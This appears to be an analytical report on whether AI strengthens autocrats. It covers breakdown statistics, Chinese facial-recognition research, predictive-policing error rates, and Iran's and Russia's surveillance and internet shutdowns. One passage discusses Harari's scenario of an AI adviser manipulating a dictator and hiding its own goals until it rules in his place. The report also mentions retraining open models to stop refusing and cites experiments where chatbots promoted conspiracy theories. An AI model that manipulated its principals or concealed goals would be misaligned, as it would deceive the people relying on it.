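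Most democracies that entered an episode of decline went on to break down. In V-Dem's count for the past 30 years, democracy later returned after 54% of breakdowns, and these recoveries made up 42% of all episodes that began in democracies. This implies that about 78% of those episodes ended in breakdown. Capacity4dev's *U-turns*, a European Union summary of V-Dem's research, reports that only 11% of declines since 1900 stopped before breakdown. Multiplying the 78% by the yearly rate of new episodes gives the yearly rate of democratic breakdown, just under 2%.

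The 78% chance of collapse applies to democracies already in serious decline, not to every democracy whose institutions start to weaken. Democracies that slip a little and recover never reach V-Dem's threshold for an episode, so the calculation excludes them. Kaufman points to a much larger number of cases in which democracy erodes without collapsing.

Breakdown has often been temporary too. Since 1900, 46% of all episodes that began in democracies have ended with a breakdown and then a reversal, on average within five years of the start of the decline. Nord (2025) gives a higher share, 52%, for all 198 episodes, including those that began in autocracies. Some of these recoveries are fragile. The V-Dem brief cites Zambia as a recent example of democracy recovering, but in the 2026 report Nord and colleagues use it to show how easily such gains can be lost.

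### Rich and old democracies

*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* covers more than 2,000 democratic and autocratic regimes between 1789 and 2016. Low income and weak growth both made breakdown more likely, as did being halfway between autocracy and full democracy.

Political scientists have long reported two thresholds beyond which democracies seem to be safe, according to *South Korea*, Ben's blog post on President Yoon's declaration of martial law. One is an income per person above Argentina's in 1975, and the other is two decades of democratic rule. South Korea was far above both in 2024. Yoon's attempt failed, so the pattern held, but passing the thresholds clearly doesn't stop leaders from trying. Hungary is an exception to the pattern, because it was richer than the Argentina of 1975 and had been a democracy for 28 years when V-Dem stopped classifying it as one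 in 2018.

About twenty of today's rich countries, including Norway, Canada and Japan, have been democracies continuously since the early 1950s, which adds up to around 1,500 country-years without a breakdown. When an event has never happened in n trials, statisticians often use 3/n as a reasonable upper limit on its rate, which gives 0.2% a year here. But this sample includes only countries that stayed democratic. Allowing for Hungary and a few disputed cases, a fair guess for the breakdown rate is about 0.1% a year, with a range from 0.05% to 0.3%.

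Applying the world average to such countries would therefore overstate their risk of breakdown about twentyfold. A rate of 2% a year implies an 18% chance within a decade, while 0.1% a year implies 1%.

The risk for the United States is harder to estimate because the country belongs to two groups with very different records. It is one of the richest and oldest democracies, but V-Dem also counts it among the countries in an episode of autocratization, and most such episodes have ended in democratic breakdown. Chin and Wright write that self-coups typically don't happen in long-established democracies like the United States, yet their list of attempts includes Donald Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 election. A rate of 0.1% now looks too low for the United States, but the 78% is probably too high, since it comes largely from younger and poorer democracies.

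### Yearly rates before AI

The ranges below reflect differences between types of country and between definitions. They are not statistical margins of error.

| Event | Yearly rate | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| An autocratic ruler loses office | About 10% | 5% in monarchies to 20% in military regimes | Geddes and colleagues, 1946–2010 |
| An autocratic regime falls | About 5% | 2% for monarchies to 13% for military regimes | Geddes and colleagues, 1946–2010 |
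| An autocracy becomes a democracy | Just under 2.5% | 2% to 3%, but lower for monarchies | Geddes and colleagues, 1946–2010 |
| A coup overthrows a democracy | About 1.4% | 0.5% to 2.5%, probably in the lower half since the Cold War | Powell and Thyne; Cline Center |
| An elected leader succeeds in a self-coup | About 0.8% | 0.8% to 1.4%, the higher figure for the past decade | Chin and Wright in Asia Times |
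| A democracy breaks down by any route | Just under 2% | 1% to 2.5% | *How democracies prevail*; V-Dem |
| A rich, long-established democracy breaks down | About 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.3% | Rough count of rich democracies since the early 1950s |

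## Judging what AI adds to an autocrat's hold on power

Insiders remove most dictators, so AI makes a ruler much more secure only if it protects him from them as well as from mass protest. Today's software works best on people the police can already name and is much worse at picking future rebels out of a whole population. There is good evidence from one country, China, that it reduces local protest, but almost no evidence on whether it prevents coups.

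### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The simplest use of AI is to identify people by their faces. If the police have everyone's identity photograph, they can use software to match camera footage against the files and find out who attended a protest. This reduces the threat of revolt because police can arrest the organisers before the next protest, and other people may stay at home if they expect the cameras to recognise them.

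The best evidence that this works comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which compares Chinese prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter. It uses news reports to identify 9,267 incidents of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, sorted into protests, demands and threats. It also identifies 28,023 contracts between facial-recognition companies and police or other security bodies, from a search of nearly three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 such companies.

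Police bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), AI purchases in the next quarter rose by 0.20 standard deviations. A fast-growing city might have both more protests and a bigger police budget, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. Thunder and heavy rain affect whether people gather on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in China, but give police no obvious reason to buy software. When the researchers counted only the unrest that these conditions predicted, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

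Police buy facial-recognition technology where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with more and less of it wouldn't show whether it works. The study instead measured how strongly each prefecture reacted to weather that favours unrest. Normally, one standard deviation more of such weather increased unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police already had one standard deviation more facial-recognition contracts, this effect was about a quarter smaller. One standard deviation more of AI and high-resolution cameras combined cut it by about half, while cameras without the software made no difference.

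Two checks support the result. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools did not dampen unrest, so the explanation is probably not that better-run prefectures buy more technology. A prefecture's past unrest also did not change how the weather affected unrest there, which makes a general crackdown after earlier protests a less likely explanation.

The study also measures how AI changes a state's need for human enforcers, which few studies do. A year after buying the technology, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

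The reduction of a quarter applies only to the extra unrest that favourable weather brings. In average weather, prefectures with more AI had almost as much unrest as the others, though that comparison is unreliable because police buy AI where they expect trouble. Given the estimate's standard error, the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a half. The data stop in 2020, two years before the lockdown protests.

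Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Even if AI had saved a quarter of the dictators brought down by uprisings or public pressure, that would be only about 15 of the 303 dictators in Svolik's table.

### Searching for opponents nobody suspects

A ruler would gain more from a system that found the leaders of an uprising before they had done anything. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that no software can do this without serious errors. A predictive system gives each person a risk score, and someone has to choose the score at which the police act. Lowering this threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

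The problem is severe because real opponents are rare. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and correctly classifies 99% of both the dangerous and the harmless. It will flag about ten real threats and about 10,000 innocent people (1% of the other 999,990), so only about one suspect in a thousand is a real threat. Calling this system "99% accurate" is misleading, because a program that cleared everyone would be 99.999% accurate and find no threats.

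The first row below is this example, and the others change one assumption at a time.

| Who the system screens, and how well | Threats found | Innocent people flagged | Real threats among suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million residents, with 1% errors | 10 of 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same, with a higher threshold that misses half the threats and flags 1 innocent in 1,000 | 5 of 10 | 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
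| The same as the first row, plus a second, independent check of every suspect, also with 1% errors | 10 of 10 | 100 | 1 in 11 |
| A thousand senior officers, ten of them plotting, with 1% errors | 10 of 10 | 10 | 1 in 2 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect false alarms to overwhelm the police, anger the public and convince people that obedience won't keep them safe. Their main example is China's pandemic health code, which gave each person a green, yellow or red status that could determine whether they were allowed to travel or even leave home. Some people got red codes with no clear explanation and no workable appeal, and resentment over this contributed to the protests of November 2022. The government lifted most of its restrictions within weeks. This is evidence that errors can harm a government, but the lockdowns gave people plenty of reason to protest even when the codes were right.

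Another of their examples supports the opposite conclusion. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their money. They did not need to predict anything, because they already knew whom they wanted to stop. The episode became a scandal, but it also showed how easily a state can restrict people's movement once it has their names.

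A ruler could accept all the arithmetic and still want the system, because it can deter people without being precise. Someone thinking of joining the opposition cares how much joining would raise his own risk, not what share of the suspects are innocent. In the first row, his risk rises from 1% to 99%. Even a much worse system will frighten people if they believe it works. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept this but call such fear a "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They expect the bluff to fail once people see the system make mistakes. It might, but seeing a harmless neighbour jailed by mistake could just as easily make people more afraid. A bigger weakness of rule by fear is that frightened people hide their grievances, so the ruler can't tell how close they are to revolt.

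Regimes can also tolerate many false alarms. Stalin's secret police worked to arrest quotas in 1937 and 1938 and shot hundreds of thousands of people, most of them innocent, and no revolution followed. A modern government could respond to an alarm with just a closer look or a warning visit. A large police state could also handle the number of alarms. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari puts Romania's communist-era secret police at about 40,000 agents, plus 400,000 informers. Romania had about 23 million people, so one scan with a 1% error rate would have produced some 230,000 false alarms, or about six per agent. The agents could not have kept up with a new scan every week if each one produced new errors.

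Newer AI could make each alarm cheap to check. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that if people have to review every case, the system loses the speed that made it attractive. But a language model can now do much of the reviewing by reading a suspect's messages and travel records at a tiny fraction of an officer's cost. The third row of the table shows how much this could help, though it is optimistic because the two checks would often make the same mistakes. For example, a student writing a thesis on revolutions may look suspicious to both.

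Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. If more computing power brings the error rate down to one in 10,000, the 10,000 false alarms become 100. Their stronger argument is that people adapt to surveillance by inventing slang, leaving their phones at home or meeting in person, so a model trained on last year's behaviour becomes outdated. Many people who join a mass protest also had no plan to do so a week earlier, so their records contain no sign of one. Easier checking should therefore help a ruler more against an organised underground than against a sudden protest.

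### Censorship and persuasion

Censorship protects a ruler by keeping people from learning how many others share their views and from agreeing on a time and place to act. Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI is good at filtering content with predictable cues. False alarms matter less in censorship than in policing, where a wrongful arrest can enrage a family. A wrongly deleted post usually annoys one person, so a censor can set a low threshold for deletion.

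Protesters can still get round the filters. In November 2022 Chinese demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words. A newer model could recognise the paper in a photograph, but someone would first have to notice what it meant and update the system. By then the protest might have spread. The Chinese government also supervises what platforms promote. Since March 2022, major platforms have had to register any recommendation algorithm that could affect public opinion or mobilise people, and update the filing when it changes. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe these rules in detail but don't measure how much dissent they prevent.

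A ruler might want his subjects to agree with him rather than just stay silent, and chatbots have become very good at changing minds. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, which found AI more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. The advantage seems to come from producing more information faster, since trained experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length.

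An AI doesn't need to tell the truth to persuade people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had language models discuss a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Later corrections reversed the increase, but a ruler who controls the media can keep corrections from reaching his subjects.

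Covert persuasion over a longer period has been much less effective. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

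Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. One open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Perhaps the covert chatbot had few chances to argue because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. A government that controlled a popular chatbot could make it raise politics more often, but users would then be more likely to notice.

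Kalla concludes that experiments with open persuasion probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. But an autocrat could, by making political conversations with a chatbot part of school, military service or applications for government jobs. Nobody knows whether the 21 points would hold if the conversations were compulsory. People who know that the dictator controls the chatbot may discount its arguments or pretend to agree.

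There is little sign outside experiments that AI is changing political opinion on a large scale. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reviewed the evidence in November and found no sign of this. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also expects influencing people to be harder in the real world than in a study. Of the ways AI could already help an autocrat, persuading the public has the weakest evidence behind it.

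### Watching officials and officers

Surveillance of the ruler's own side guards against coups and is statistically easier than searching a whole population, as the last row of the table shows. A government has only a few thousand senior officers and officials, and it already knows who they are, where they work and whom they call. Plotters are also a larger share of this group than rebels are of the general population, and if half the suspects are guilty, the secret police can investigate them all.

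Wrongly suspecting a general is more dangerous than wrongly suspecting a shopkeeper, though. The shopkeeper can do little about it, but the general commands troops and may decide that a coup is safer than waiting to be arrested. Surveillance may also miss real plotters, who can leave their phones at home and may need only a few people they have trusted for decades. Beraja and colleagues measured street unrest, so their results can't show how well AI would work against conspirators inside the regime.

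AI could also help a ruler find out what his officials are hiding from him. Von Knebel (2026) suggests in *Tearing at the Seams?* that better information processing could remove one of autocracy's traditional weaknesses. Anastasopoulos and Lian are doubtful, because officials supply the system's data. If Beijing rewards local leaders for stability, they report fewer incidents, and if it demands vigilance, they report more threats. Software trained on such reports will reproduce their lies and make them look more precise. Whether AI gives the ruler better information probably depends on the source of its data, since it can bypass dishonest officials by reading phone and bank records directly but not by summarising their reports.

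Somebody also has to run the surveillance. The head of the secret police would have access to everyone's secrets, perhaps including the dictator's, and could keep his own name off the list of suspects. The dictator could set up a second agency to watch the first, as many have done, but he would then depend on two security chiefs.

### Replacing the men with guns

Automated soldiers would change an incumbent's position far more than surveillance does, because they might not refuse to fire on a crowd. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* describes unmanned vehicles as "cheap, effective, and loyal weapons against protestors". Von Knebel thinks military AI could also make coups less likely, though both claims are predictions.

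Whether a ruler could rely on such an army would depend on how he shared control of it. Suppose three commanders can each direct the whole army. If each has a 1% chance of turning against him in a given year, the chance of a coup is about 3% a year. If he instead required any two of the three to approve an order, two commanders would have to turn on him in the same year. The chance of that would be about 0.03% if they decided independently, but higher in practice because one plotter can recruit another.

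But the same rule would let two commanders stop him from using the army on a crowd, so he would again depend on people who might refuse. Keeping sole control would solve that problem, but then nobody could use the army if he fell ill, and anyone who stole his password could use it themselves.

Building an automated army would also take years, and officers would still command human troops during that time. Those who expected to lose their influence would have a reason to act before the transition was complete, so automation might raise the risk of a coup before lowering it.

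AI could also weaken a ruler's rivals through the economy. Kaire (2026) argues in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* that a new source of wealth lets a dictator bring in new allies and rely less on the established elite. If the people who grow rich from AI owe their success to him, he can use their support against party bosses and generals. In China, one of Xi Jinping's closest allies heads the commission that oversees science and technology. The state has promoted AI firms that fit Xi's priorities and disciplined more independent technology entrepreneurs.

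Kaire's argument grew out of his research on dictators who opened up their economies. Those with powerful elites often repressed the opposition more harshly to reassure insiders who feared losing influence, while those with weak elites had no need to. If the same holds for AI, a ruler with a dependent new elite might be harder to overthrow but feel less pressure to repress outsiders. Kaire says it is too early to know how far this has gone in China. The effect should also be smaller in a country that imports its AI, because most of the new fortunes will be abroad. Engineers whom nobody else can replace are also not very dependent on the ruler.

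The opposite danger is that the dictator comes to depend on the AI. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari points out that powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, while no democratic revolution ever toppled one. An AI that chose what the ruler read and advised him on whom to trust would be another powerful subordinate, and it could play on his suspicions until he ruled in name only. Harari adds in the Spotmedia interview that an AI could capture a dictatorship more easily than a democracy, because it would need to manipulate only one paranoid man. In the United States it might also face opposition from Congress, the courts, the states and the press.

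Harari's examples are human courtiers, who wanted power for themselves. His conclusion follows only if AI systems also come to pursue goals of their own and hide those goals well enough to keep the ruler's trust. But even a system without its own goals could endanger the ruler, because a security chief, a foreign supplier or a hostile intelligence service could tamper with it so that it accused loyal generals and cleared disloyal ones.

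If either version came true, the dictator would lose power but his subjects might gain nothing. An autocracy run by an AI, or by the security chief who controls it, could be just as hard to remove as one run by the dictator. Although Harari's argument gives dictators good reason to be cautious with AI, it gives little reason to expect that AI will make dictatorships fall.

### Getting AI without a frontier laboratory

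Few autocrats have domestic companies that can build the best AI, but the rest can buy surveillance systems from abroad. Beraja and colleagues identified 176 export deals by Chinese facial-recognition firms. Police spending on repression in China seems to have helped such firms develop software and sell it abroad. A firm whose first government contract came from the police in a prefecture with recent unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting as a firm with a contract from another part of government.

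A ruler can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, to read and write text. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention DeepSeek and Qwen, both from Chinese firms. The maker can't switch off a downloaded copy or see what a government does with it, and the government's engineers can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Refusals can be an obstacle in closed models. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories.

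Mass surveillance of text doesn't require the most capable models, which are often closed. If the 10 million people in a country each write 1,000 words of messages a day, they produce 10 billion words, or roughly 15 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If a small open model costs ten cents per million tokens to run, reading everything would cost about $1,500 a day. Obtaining the messages would be much harder, because many apps encrypt them so that only the sender and recipient can read them.

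A government that needs more computing power than it owns can rent it from data centres abroad, or have foreign firms build them at home, as the Gulf monarchies are doing. A foreign provider can raise its prices or cut the customer off, and its own government can order it to. A police force that needs only a small model for reading messages has little to fear from this, because it can buy the hardware once and keep it. A ruler who wanted AI to replace his officials and soldiers would need far more computing power and regular repairs and updates, so a supplier who withdrew could leave him without a working army.

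## Checking the claim against Iran and Russia

Iran's rulers survived a nationwide uprising and the killing of their supreme leader in 2026, and Russia's survived a mercenary army's march on Moscow in 2023. Older methods explain most of this, although both governments had been using facial recognition for years by then. In Iran, enough armed men were willing to shoot thousands of people, and in Russia, the president made a hurried deal with the leader of the mutiny.

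### Cameras and the headscarf rules

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. In September 2022 a young woman named Mahsa Amini died in custody after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf. Protests followed in every province, and security forces killed hundreds of people. The United Nations put the death toll at 551, according to *From Coercion to Code*, a history of Iran's digital policing in the Middle East Quarterly.

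After 2022 the Iranian government moved much of its dress code enforcement from street patrols to machines. Cameras in stations, on roads and on university campuses compare faces with ID photos in state databases. An official app called Nazer, released in 2023, lets people report an uncovered woman by her car's number plate, and the system automatically sends her a warning. Since spring 2025 residential and commercial buildings with four or more units have had to install cameras whose footage the police can view. Officials also announced that women who broke the dress code would lose access to their bank accounts and domestic flights.

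Software should do well at this task. The state has photographs to match against, and a camera can see the offence. Offenders are also common, so the calibration dilemma of searching for very rare people hardly arises. Yet Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the cameras were failing to stop women from defying the rules even before the uprising of 2026. Punishing offenders was probably always harder than identifying them. Warnings are easy to send, but officers still have to impound the cars, and freezing the accounts of millions of women turns them against the government. In December 2024 the government shelved a harsher headscarf law that parliament had already passed.

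Cameras have been more useful for tracking down particular people. *Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026), an investigation for the journalism network Forbidden Stories, describes a man whom a bank's camera filmed handing out protest leaflets. Security forces obtained the footage and went to his 13-year-old daughter's school to arrest her. She was badly injured as they chased her. The case shows how dangerous a recording can be, but an officer could have recognised the father in it without any software.

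### How the state cut off the internet

The uprising began on 28 December 2025 at Tehran's Grand Bazaar as a protest over the cost of living. Within days the crowds were calling for the end of the regime. By 2 January the protests had spread across the country, and they peaked on 8 and 9 January. Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) puts the number of protesters in the tens of thousands, while Anastasopoulos and Lian say there were millions in all 31 provinces.

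At first the authorities slowed or cut connections only in particular districts, which causes no obvious drop in national traffic. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) uses public measurements to reconstruct what happened next. On the afternoon of 8 January, the state telecommunications company withdrew nearly all the country's routes for IPv6, the newer of the internet's two addressing systems. Few users would have noticed, because IPv6 carried less than 1% of the traffic entering Iran. Filterwatch, a group that monitors the Iranian internet, thinks the purpose was to push everyone onto the older system, IPv4, which the state's filters can inspect more easily.

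IPv4 traffic began to collapse at about 8 p.m. in Tehran and had almost stopped by 10.15 p.m. Iran used a different method from the one it had used in 2019. Networks announce routes so that the rest of the internet can send data to their addresses. In 2019 Iran mainly withdrew these announcements, which left outside networks with no route to it. In 2026 about 98% of the IPv4 routes stayed in place, and filters at the edge of the national network discarded the traffic.

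Leaving the routes in place let the state choose whom to reconnect. It had spent over a decade building a domestic network so that banks and local apps would keep working during a shutdown. On 8 January it switched that network off too, along with mobile phones, many landlines and even the unrestricted "white" SIM cards it gives to favoured users. Text messages returned on 15 and 16 January, followed by selected newsrooms and businesses, domestic apps and Google Search. Broader access returned on 27 January, but in mid-February traffic was still at 59% of its earlier level. Filterwatch describes the result as a system that blocks everything by default and opens only approved services.

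Volunteers with Starlink satellite terminals connected thousands of others during the blackout, though the government was reportedly jamming the signals with military equipment (Prakash, 2026, *Iran’s internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation*). Filterwatch cites an estimate that the shutdown cost 5 trillion tomans, or tens of millions of dollars, a day.

A shutdown of this kind requires filters and control over the telephone companies but no AI, and it even undermines AI surveillance. Iranians have to use domestic apps for banking and public services, and the police lost the data from those apps when the domestic network went down. A government confident that its software could identify the organisers would have had good reason to leave the network running and watch. Iran's rulers evidently cared more about stopping people from talking to each other than about watching them.

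### How many people the security forces killed

Security forces fired on the crowds with assault rifles and machine guns, and the blackout hid much of the killing. Estimates of the death toll differ by a factor of more than ten. The Iranian government gave a total in January. The Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA), an Iranian group based in the United States, counts only deaths it has confirmed individually. RUSI's *Is Iran at a Tipping Point?*, a commentary from a London defence institute, repeats two early estimates by others. In September a UN fact-finding mission reported that killings had taken place "on a massive scale in all provinces", according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

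| Who gave the figure | When | People killed |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed sources, cited by RUSI | January 2026 | More than 2,500 in one estimate, 16,500 in another |
| Iranian government | Late January 2026 | 3,117, including members of the security forces |
| HRANA | Mid-February 2026 | A little over 7,000 confirmed, with more cases under review |
| Early estimates, cited by Abdelilah and Métézeau | March 2026 | More than 30,000 in 48 hours |
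| Anastasopoulos and Lian | April 2026 | Possibly more than 30,000 |
| UN fact-finding mission | September 2026 | No total, but at least 221 children |

HRANA's count is best read as a minimum, because frightened families have good reason not to report deaths. The figure of 30,000 might be right, but it began as an early estimate made while the country was largely offline. Even the government's count is more than five times the UN's death toll for the 2022 protests. Iran had far more surveillance technology in 2026 than in 2022, yet it still had to kill many more people to clear the streets. The comparison is imperfect, because the economy was worse and the crowds were angrier in 2026, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that surveillance had made force less necessary.

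### The war and the new supreme leader

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and the first day's strikes killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, supreme leader since 1989. The airstrikes also killed the commander of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the armed force that protects the regime, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026). President Donald Trump told Iranians to take over their government once the bombing ended. Some danced in the streets at the news of Khamenei's death. The IRGC sent a text message warning that it would treat any disturbance as cooperation with the enemy, and there was no second uprising.

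About a week later, the regime named Khamenei's son Mojtaba as his successor (Hafezi and McDowall, *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, 2026). The strike that killed his father had injured him, and he has not appeared in public since. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026), a group of military, clerical and civilian figures was making the decisions at the start of July, and it was unclear how much power Mojtaba had.

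By December that had begun to change. *Tehran Games* (Azizi 2026) describes a supreme leader consolidating his power through written orders and chosen deputies. In August he put Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the IRGC in the 1980s, in charge of the national security council. Rezaei said on 30 November that the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for Gulf oil, would stay closed until Washington accepted Iran's terms.

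Surveillance of the population did not protect the ruler from a foreign missile, but in the terms that Geddes and colleagues use, the regime survived his fall. It survived in large part because the state had a large officer corps, a clerical establishment and an agreed way of choosing a leader, and so could replace him within days.

The repression has continued. Reuters' October report, based on interviews with more than 75 human rights experts, lawyers and ordinary Iranians, describes the fiercest crackdown in decades. Intelligence officers threatened to arrest the mother of a 23-year-old woman in Istanbul over the daughter's Instagram posts. Police dragged a 15-year-old boy out of bed, and he next appeared blindfolded in a confession video. HRANA counted at least 2,003 executions in the past year, 29% more than the year before, according to Iran International's *Iran executed over 2,000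 people in past year, rights group says* (2026).

### What is known about FindFace

The best-documented AI system in Iran's security services is FindFace, a facial-recognition program made by the Russian company NtechLab. Abdelilah and Métézeau used leaked contracts to trace its sale. In August 2019 NtechLab licensed an Iranian start-up to install the software, and another firm, Kama, whose head belongs to the IRGC, later took over the business. One licence with no time limit, sold in November 2020 for about €80,000, covered searches of recorded video for up to 100 million faces. A 2021 contract, worth about €180,000, covered live identification from 200 cameras. A university in Tehran and the city of Mashhad also bought facial-recognition software.

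An internal Kama document confirms that two security agencies used FindFace. FindFace can also list the people who appear alongside a target, which would help police identify a protester's friends. Iran acquired these serious capabilities for the price of a flat, despite heavy sanctions. Still, 200 live cameras are very few for a country of about 90 million people, though other contracts may be secret.

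Nobody has shown that the police used FindFace in January 2026. Abdelilah and Métézeau quote Nima Fatemi, an Iranian cybersecurity researcher, who assumes it was running because the regime needed every resource it had, but they add that this is impossible to verify on the ground. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) calls the use of FindFace "very likely". On FindFace, however, it relies on the Forbidden Stories investigation and Fatemi's judgement, so it is not independent confirmation.

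Recorded Future also found a "notable absence" of newly documented AI systems in the crackdown. The blackout may partly explain this, since it hid most of what the police were doing. But the finding is more credible because Recorded Future sells intelligence about digital threats and has little commercial reason to understate AI's role. The company attributes the regime's survival to methods Iran had used for years, some of which AI made faster.

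| | Documented | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| Headscarf enforcement | Cameras, the Nazer app and automatic warnings | That they changed how most women dress |
| FindFace | Purchases since 2019 and use by two security agencies | Use against the protesters of January 2026 |
| Arrests after the uprising | Tens of thousands of detentions | That face matching identified many of the detainees |
| The internet shutdown | Filtering at the network's edge and approved lists | Any important role for AI |

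### Iran with and without AI

The Islamic Republic has survived mass protest without AI before. In 2009 millions of people marched against an election result they believed was rigged. The government had almost no facial recognition and only a moderate ability to block websites. It sent in patrols, militias and plainclothes agents, and had arrested some 4,000 people by September. To identify others, it published photographs of protesters and offered rewards for their names. *From Coercion to Code* judges that these methods used a lot of manpower and secured only temporary obedience.

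In January 2026 the Iranian government again had enough people willing to use force. RUSI saw few credible signs of senior defections, and little sign that the government had needed its elite units. The regular army publicly backed the government during street protests for the first time. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that the government used foreign Shia militias. If so, it had an old substitute for the robot soldiers that worry writers on AI, because foreign fighters are unlikely to have relatives among the protesters.

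A reasonable guess is that the regime would have had about an 85% or 90% chance of surviving January without facial recognition. If so, AI could have added at most 15 percentage points, and the thin evidence suggests it added far fewer. The main threat to the regime was that its armed men would refuse to shoot, and cameras pointed at the crowd do little to prevent that.

AI could have mattered more in the weeks after the shooting. Fatemi points out that FindFace can process recordings later, so police can collect video during a protest and make arrests once the streets are calm. If police found many of the tens of thousands of detainees this way, the software may have helped to prevent a second uprising when Khamenei died in February. But people had good reason to stay at home anyway, because they had just seen thousands of others shot and were now also being bombed.

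Police files could settle much of this by showing what share of detainees the police had identified by face matching, and whether those people included organisers whom informers and seized phones had missed. Researchers could also compare cities that had the software with similar cities that didn't, as Beraja and colleagues did for China. Mashhad had bought it and Tehran's metro had tried it out, so a sharper fall in protest there than elsewhere, after allowing for the number of troops, would be evidence that AI helped suppress protest. Evidence about the regime's own side would matter most. If leaked records showed that software had exposed officers who were planning to defect in January, AI might well have been decisive, since this could help explain the lack of visible defections.

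### Cameras in Moscow

Russia uses the same technology on a much larger scale in Moscow. The city has more than 200,000 cameras, and since 2020 it has run facial recognition on a large part of the network, including the metro. Much of the software came from NtechLab, a company with close ties to Rostec, the state arms and technology group. Abdelilah and Métézeau report that NtechLab's FindFace has helped the authorities track independent journalists and supporters of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

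One early target was Nikolay Glukhin, who in August 2019 rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of his protest online and arrested him in the metro a week later. He won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but by then Russia had left the court's jurisdiction. After the large demonstrations for Navalny in early 2021, police went to the homes of people whom cameras had recorded in the crowd. In 2022 police went further, stopping known activists at metro stations on days when they expected protests, before any had begun.

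Police already had names and photographs in these cases, so the software's task was easy. The cameras' effect on protest is harder to judge. The Navalny demonstrations drew tens of thousands of people in Moscow a year after the citywide system began, so the cameras alone did not deter them. Protest became much rarer after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but around the same time new laws threatened critics of the war with long prison sentences, and many of the people most likely to protest left the country.

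The authorities have also used the cameras to find men avoiding military service. During the mobilisation of autumn 2022, police in the Moscow metro stopped men whom the system had flagged and handed them over to recruitment offices. The city's military commissioner said in 2023 that cameras would help find conscripts. A law passed that year added an electronic register. A summons counts as delivered once it appears online, and a man who has received one may not leave the country. If he still doesn't report, he can lose the right to drive or take out a loan.

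The register may matter more for entrenchment than the cameras. In September 2022 hundreds of thousands of men escaped the mobilisation by crossing a border, and the register makes that much harder because it is linked to border control. But a government could have built it without modern AI, since it is a list with automatic penalties. The Kremlin has also avoided a second mobilisation and instead attracted volunteers with large payments. That suggests it doesn't trust its surveillance to contain the anger that another call-up would cause.

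### Max, mobile shutdowns and scarce chips

Russia has been trying to move private conversation onto a service it can read. VK, an internet company controlled by people close to the Kremlin, launched a messenger called Max in March 2025. Since September 2025, sellers have had to install it on every new phone. Regulators restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025 and moved to block WhatsApp entirely in February 2026. Max has no end-to-end encryption, so its operator can read the messages and hand them to the security services. This removes the main obstacle to mass surveillance by language models, but that doesn't mean the security services already use them on Max.

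Since May 2025 the Russian authorities have also cut off mobile internet across whole regions, often for hours or days. They say Ukrainian drones use the mobile networks to navigate, which is at least partly true. In September 2025 the government introduced a list of approved sites and services that stay available during the cuts. Iran's system after January 2026 works on the same principle. Prakash notes that both countries are reportedly working towards a "kill switch" that could cut them off from the global internet quickly and for long periods. Whatever the original reason for the Russian shutdowns, officials now have practice imposing them and the public is used to them.

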